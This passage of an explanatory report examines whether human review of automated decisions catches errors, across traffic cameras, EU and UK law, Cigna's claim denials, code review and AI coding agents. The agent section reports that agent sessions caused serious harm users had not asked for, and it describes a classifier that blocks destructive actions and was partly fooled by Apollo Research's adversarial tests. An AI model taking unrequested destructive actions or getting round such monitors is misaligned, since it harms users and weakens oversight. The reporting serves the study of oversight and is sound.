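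Better tools can also improve review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who check debt-collection cases in which the defendant has not responded, much like a driver who ignores a ticket. An AI assistant helped them check the collector's documents against the legal requirements. Reviewers with the assistant made 62% fewer errors about the debt's balance and 48% fewer about the debtor's address than people working alone, and they reviewed cases 24% to 34% faster. They also rejected more of the invalid cases without rejecting more valid ones. This is evidence that AI can help people review documents and that poor review is not inevitable, but it does not show that people can correct an AI.

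Green could answer that Queensland illustrates the problem. The state can use a detector whose flags are mostly wrong only because reviewers remove the errors, and it hasn't published how many wrong fines still get through. Neither side can settle the case without knowing what share of the wrong flags reviewers catch.

Green proposes institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its planned human review works, and get public approval before starting. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes keeping individual reviewers but giving them less to do alone. In its example of a hiring system, one person can disregard the AI's assessment of an applicant, while others monitor the whole system and can switch it off. In a camera program, the people monitoring the system would compare ticket counts and inspect settings. To meet Green's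 standard of evidence, the agency could plant errors in the cases under review during the warning period and publish the share that reviewers caught before it issued any fines.

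## Human review of AI decisions in law and in practice

European laws already give human review an important role in AI decisions. The main ones describe what kind of human involvement counts, but none requires an agency to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, as Green's standard of evidence would. Baltimore's nine seconds of review per ticket is a useful test of how much involvement these laws require.

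### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organization may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents.

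Involving a person takes a decision outside Article 22. In guidelines from 2017, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that this involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). A reviewer who approves every score without weighing it is not meaningfully involved.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, a camera vendor's flag could itself be an automated decision if the officer nearly always follows it.

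Neither the article nor the ruling sets a minimum review time. Nine seconds might be enough to check a sharp picture of a single car, and an officer who regularly rejected tickets could cite those rejections as evidence of real review. The SCHUFA test is harder to pass, because an officer with nine seconds can rely on little except the machine's conclusion. But the test measures how much officers rely on the machine, not how often it is wrong, and officers reviewing tickets from an extremely accurate camera would also agree with it almost every time.

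Police fines usually fall under a separate EU directive on law enforcement, which has a similar rule. Under either text, a country can pass a law that allows fully automatic decisions, if that law includes safeguards for the people affected.

The largest recent penalty for unlawful automated decision-making came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and 171 French drivers had complained (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) reports that nobody reviewed the deactivations between 2018 and 2022 and that Uber has appealed. Because there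 was no review at all, the authority did not have to decide whether a hurried review would have been enough.

Another Court of Justice ruling, from February 2025, could help people find errors. It requires organizations to explain the procedure and principles they actually applied in a person's case. A company that considers this information a trade secret must take that claim to an authority or court rather than refuse to answer. Queensland drivers have had no such help getting information about the cameras used to fine them.

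### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The UK rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the change took effect on February 5, 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Data Protection Act 2018 uses the same test for the police and other law enforcement bodies, in a section headed *Automated processing and significant decisions*.

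The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, explained the test in draft guidance of March 31, 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should:

- review the decision at a point when the review can still change the outcome;
- be able to influence that outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
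- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should meet these criteria for every decision, and the organization should record how the reviewer was involved. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because nobody looks at the decisions in between. The draft lists fines among the decisions with legal effects.

These criteria cover information, competence and authority, but they address time only indirectly. An officer who spends nine seconds on a ticket could perhaps consider two photographs and a speed reading. The New Orleans officers who decided within three seconds could not have watched a 12-second video, so those approvals would probably not meet the criteria. The criteria apply to each decision, so longer reviews of other tickets would not make up for them.

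Some cameras might fall outside the test. The draft says that a system makes no decision of its own when it only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. An agency could argue that a speed camera does the same when it compares a reading with a threshold. That argument would be much weaker for a camera that determines whether the object in a driver's hand is a phone.

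An agency that fails the test has not necessarily broken the law. The ICO describes the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards" instead of a prohibition with exceptions, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. Most automated decisions are therefore lawful if people can contest them and ask for a human to step in. Camera programs suggest that few people will. Vehicle owners in New York contested about 3% of their tickets, although they could contest them online.

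The guidance could still change. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) keeps the previous version available until the new one is final, and on November 13 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that, after contact with more than 30 employers, the ICO found that they often relied on automated hiring tools without effective human oversight. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also cites evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

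### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a company that supplies a high-risk AI system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. A separate article requires the organization using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

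An agency could meet many of Article 14's requirements with a reject button and a training course, and still give its reviewers only nine seconds per case. The article also requires oversight to be proportionate to the risk. A regulator could use that to object to nine-second reviews of asylum claims, but would have a weaker case against equally short reviews of $40 fines. Reviewers who have been warned about automation bias may still be influenced by it.

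For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Washington's experience suggests that a second reviewer adds less when both reviewers see the same unclear picture.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*) postponed them. For the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, the duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The date is now December 2, 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's regulator. Annex III includes some uses in law enforcement, employment and credit assessment, as the National Law Review notes, but it's unclear whether it would cover a camera that detects phones.

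### Cigna's bulk denials

American health insurers often have to let a doctor decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to flag claims in which the procedure and the diagnosis did not match under the company's criteria. Cigna's doctors then rejected claims in bulk without opening the patients' files. Internal documents showed that they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

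That comes to 100 hours of work. At two minutes a claim, it would have taken 10,000 hours, or about 30 doctors working full time for the two months.

Cigna disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds, but the number of denials alone suggests that reviews were very short. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Even if she had done nothing else during a 168-hour working month, she would have had about ten seconds for each, close to the average in Baltimore. One of the claims was from Nick van Terheyden, a physician, for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a suspected vitamin D deficiency.

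Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Their insurance plans said that a medical director would decide medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its doctors did so by using its system. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (March 2025) rejected a reading of the plan under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The court also held that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of a California law that reserves denials based on medical necessity for qualified professionals. The judge reasoned that if doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim, they could not even oversee the algorithm.

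The California court took a stricter view of whether a click counts as human review than Florida's Supreme Court did for camera tickets, but the cases are not equivalent. It was interpreting an insurance plan and a health statute, and at that stage it had to assume the patients' allegations were true. It also dismissed their direct claim for unpaid benefits. As in most camera litigation, the surviving claims concern who made the decision more than whether it was wrong.

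In its defense, Cigna says in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025) that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial, and that they would reverse a denial on appeal if shown that the service was necessary. Cigna says the process was also meant to speed up the approval of valid claims.

A doctor can quickly compare two codes with a policy, just as reviewers in Chicago compared each yellow light with the threshold they had been given. But this check can't reveal that the policy is wrong or that the patient is an exception, because the evidence for that is in the patient's file. Relying on appeals leaves the patient to find the error. According to the complaint, Cigna also saved money on each denial, so it had the same conflict of interest as a city that keeps the fines.

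The case may eventually produce better evidence. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The parties proposed a schedule under which arguments over whether the case can go ahead as a class action would continue until March 2027.

A similar suit accuses UnitedHealth of using an algorithm called nH Predict to deny care. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* that the judge let the case continue after a serious legal challenge, and that UnitedHealth has had to disclose some internal records. Social media posts about the suit cite a 90% error rate. The complaint bases that number on denials that patients appealed, so it does not describe all denials, just as Judge Sussman's hearings did not describe all of Chicago's tickets.

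Legislators have mostly responded by insisting on a human decision. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting an AI tool deny care on grounds of medical necessity and has required a licensed professional to consider the patient's own circumstances. This requires more than a signature, but an insurer could still comply formally while giving its doctors too little time to consider each patient. Other states were considering limits, according to NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed*, which also cites a US Senate committee report linking AI-based claims software to a surge in denials of care after hospital stays.

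### Software: twice the output and no more reversals

Programmers review each other's work too. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally approves it before it becomes part of the product. AI now writes much of this code, so reviewers have far more to read.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 they had roughly doubled it. Total pull requests were 3.1 times their early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

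Human review became thinner:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

If these shares apply to the same periods as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, from 11% of the old total to 32% of a total three times as large.

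The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, although one would expect more bad code to get through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This looks like a counterexample to the camera programs, because people checked a smaller share of the work and nothing visibly went wrong.

The strength of this evidence depends on which errors lead to reversals. Developers reverse a change when somebody notices a serious problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. They may repair a smaller fault with another change, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. Like New Orleans's count of tickets dismissed for apparent mistakes, the share of changes reversed reflects only errors that came to light.

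The share of changes that are reversed can even stay the same while quality gets worse. Suppose that 5% of changes contain a defect and developers notice and reverse a fifth of those, so 1% of all changes are reversed. If hurried review lets the defect rate double to 10%, and developers notice only a tenth of the defects because they read less code, the share reversed is still 1%.

He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. They also found that bug fixes per developer had risen 2.6-fold, more than pull requests overall, but they couldn't tell whether the bugs were new or old.

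Still, the study is good evidence against a sudden failure. Broken software is often discovered when a test fails or a customer complains, so a collapse in quality would probably have shown up in the reversals. By contrast, when a driver pays a wrong ticket, there is no record of the error. AI tools had also taken over much of the checking, so the company had replaced human review more than removed it. And a reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment. But the study can't show how many defects reviewers missed. To estimate that, the company could ask experienced engineers to re-examine a random sample of changes approved before and after the order.

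### AI agents that ask before acting

AI agents that write and run code can delete files or send data to outsiders, so many ask for permission before they act. The user has to review these requests, often dozens or hundreds of times a day. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, calls the result "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most of the commands are probably safe. The same users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. Some of those rejections must reflect taste, but people evidently read and object when asked about something they care about.

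Anthropic also measured a catch rate, which hardly any camera program has done. While 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

An automated classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it had allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

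The testers may have been less careful than people working on their own projects, because they had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. Anthropic was also testing its own product. The catch rate alone is not enough for a comparison, because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic did not report how many safe commands its classifier would have blocked in the same test.

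Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own settings, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Many users had already stopped reviewing some or all of the agent's actions. By June 2026, almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. On August 14, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans. It blocks actions that appear destructive or irreversible and lets the rest proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a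 similar automatic review mode.

The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. They would then face fewer but more important questions, which may suit human attention better than hundreds of routine ones. This also makes the classifier's mistakes more important. When the testing company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, the classifier missed 12% at first and 7% after improvements. Those attacks were designed to fool it, so the miss rate for ordinary commands should be lower.

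### Practices worth copying from camera programs

Camera programs have tried, or failed to try, several practices that would suit other kinds of AI decision:

| Practice | What it would detect | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded review time | Approvals too fast for anyone to have examined the evidence | Very little, since most software can store the times; reviewers may learn to wait before clicking |
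| Planted errors | The catch rate for the kinds of error planted | Staff time to prepare realistic cases and keep them from taking effect |
| Independent re-review of samples | Wrong approvals and wrong rejections | About 33 hours for 1,000 tickets at two minutes each; far more for complex cases |
| Monitoring of totals | Wrong dates, duplicate charges, broken sensors and sudden changes | A few automatic searches and someone to investigate alarms |
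| Pay unrelated to volume | Nothing directly, but it removes a reason to pass doubtful cases | The buyer may pay for capacity it doesn't use and must watch for careless rejections |
| Access to underlying data | False measurements and mistakes in the vendor's screening | Storage, privacy protection and perhaps a higher contract price |
| Automatic refunds | Nothing directly, but they reach people who never complained | The money returned, plus the work of tracing everyone affected |

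Review times can show that review is bad, but not that it is good. To show that it is good, an organization needs to recheck a sample of decisions or plant errors for reviewers to find. In experiments, planting errors also helped people find real errors. Under the ICO's draft, an organization could check samples in addition to reviewing each decision, but not instead of doing so.

Independent doctors would need 125 hours to recheck 500 denied claims if they opened each file and spent 15 minutes on it. That is more than the 100 hours in which Cigna's doctors allegedly denied 300,000 claims, but it would be a small expense for a large insurer.

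Refunds work best when an error affects many people in the same way. If an insurer discovers that one of its coding rules was wrong, it can search for every claim the rule rejected and pay them all, just as Alexandria's police refunded drivers ticketed by a camera that should have been off. The prospect of these payments also gives the insurer a financial reason to test a rule before using it. The insurer can't search for one-off errors this way, so it would have to rely on samples and appeals to find them.

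### Where the comparison breaks down

A ticket usually depends on a simple factual question, such as whether a car was going 38 miles per hour, and comes with a picture that a reviewer may be able to use to answer it. An auditor with better evidence can say that the reviewer was wrong. But many AI decisions have no agreed right answer. Two competent doctors may disagree about whether a scan was necessary, and two managers may disagree about which applicant to interview.

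Scientific peer review is an extreme example. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. Two human reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism only 3.4% of the time. The figure was 5.1% for a human and an AI, and 20.9% for two AI reviewers. Reviewers can make different criticisms and still be right, because a paper can have many faults and each reviewer finds a few of them. Of the points that only the AI reviewers had raised, 81.8% were correct.

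A catch rate makes little sense in such a case, because nobody has a complete list of the errors. An organization can still plant clear mistakes, such as a dangerous command or a medical record from the wrong patient, but a reviewer who catches those may be poor at harder judgments. The organization could also give the same cases to two reviewers separately. Frequent disagreement would show that outcomes depend on the reviewer, although agreement wouldn't prove that both were right.

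Camera errors are also more stable than AI errors. A radar that misreads trucks will keep misreading them until someone repairs or moves it, so last year's audit remains useful. A company may replace its AI model several times a year, and the new one can make different mistakes. Unlike a speed camera measuring trucks, an AI agent reading web pages may also encounter input that someone designed to mislead it.

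Lessons from the camera programs could be too pessimistic or too optimistic for AI decisions with higher stakes. Cities put little effort into reviewing a $40 fine, and a doctor or engineer may take more care over a decision with serious consequences. But a city can correct a mistaken fine by returning the $40 with interest. Compensating a patient who went without treatment is much harder, and a company can't recover private data that an AI agent has sent to a stranger.
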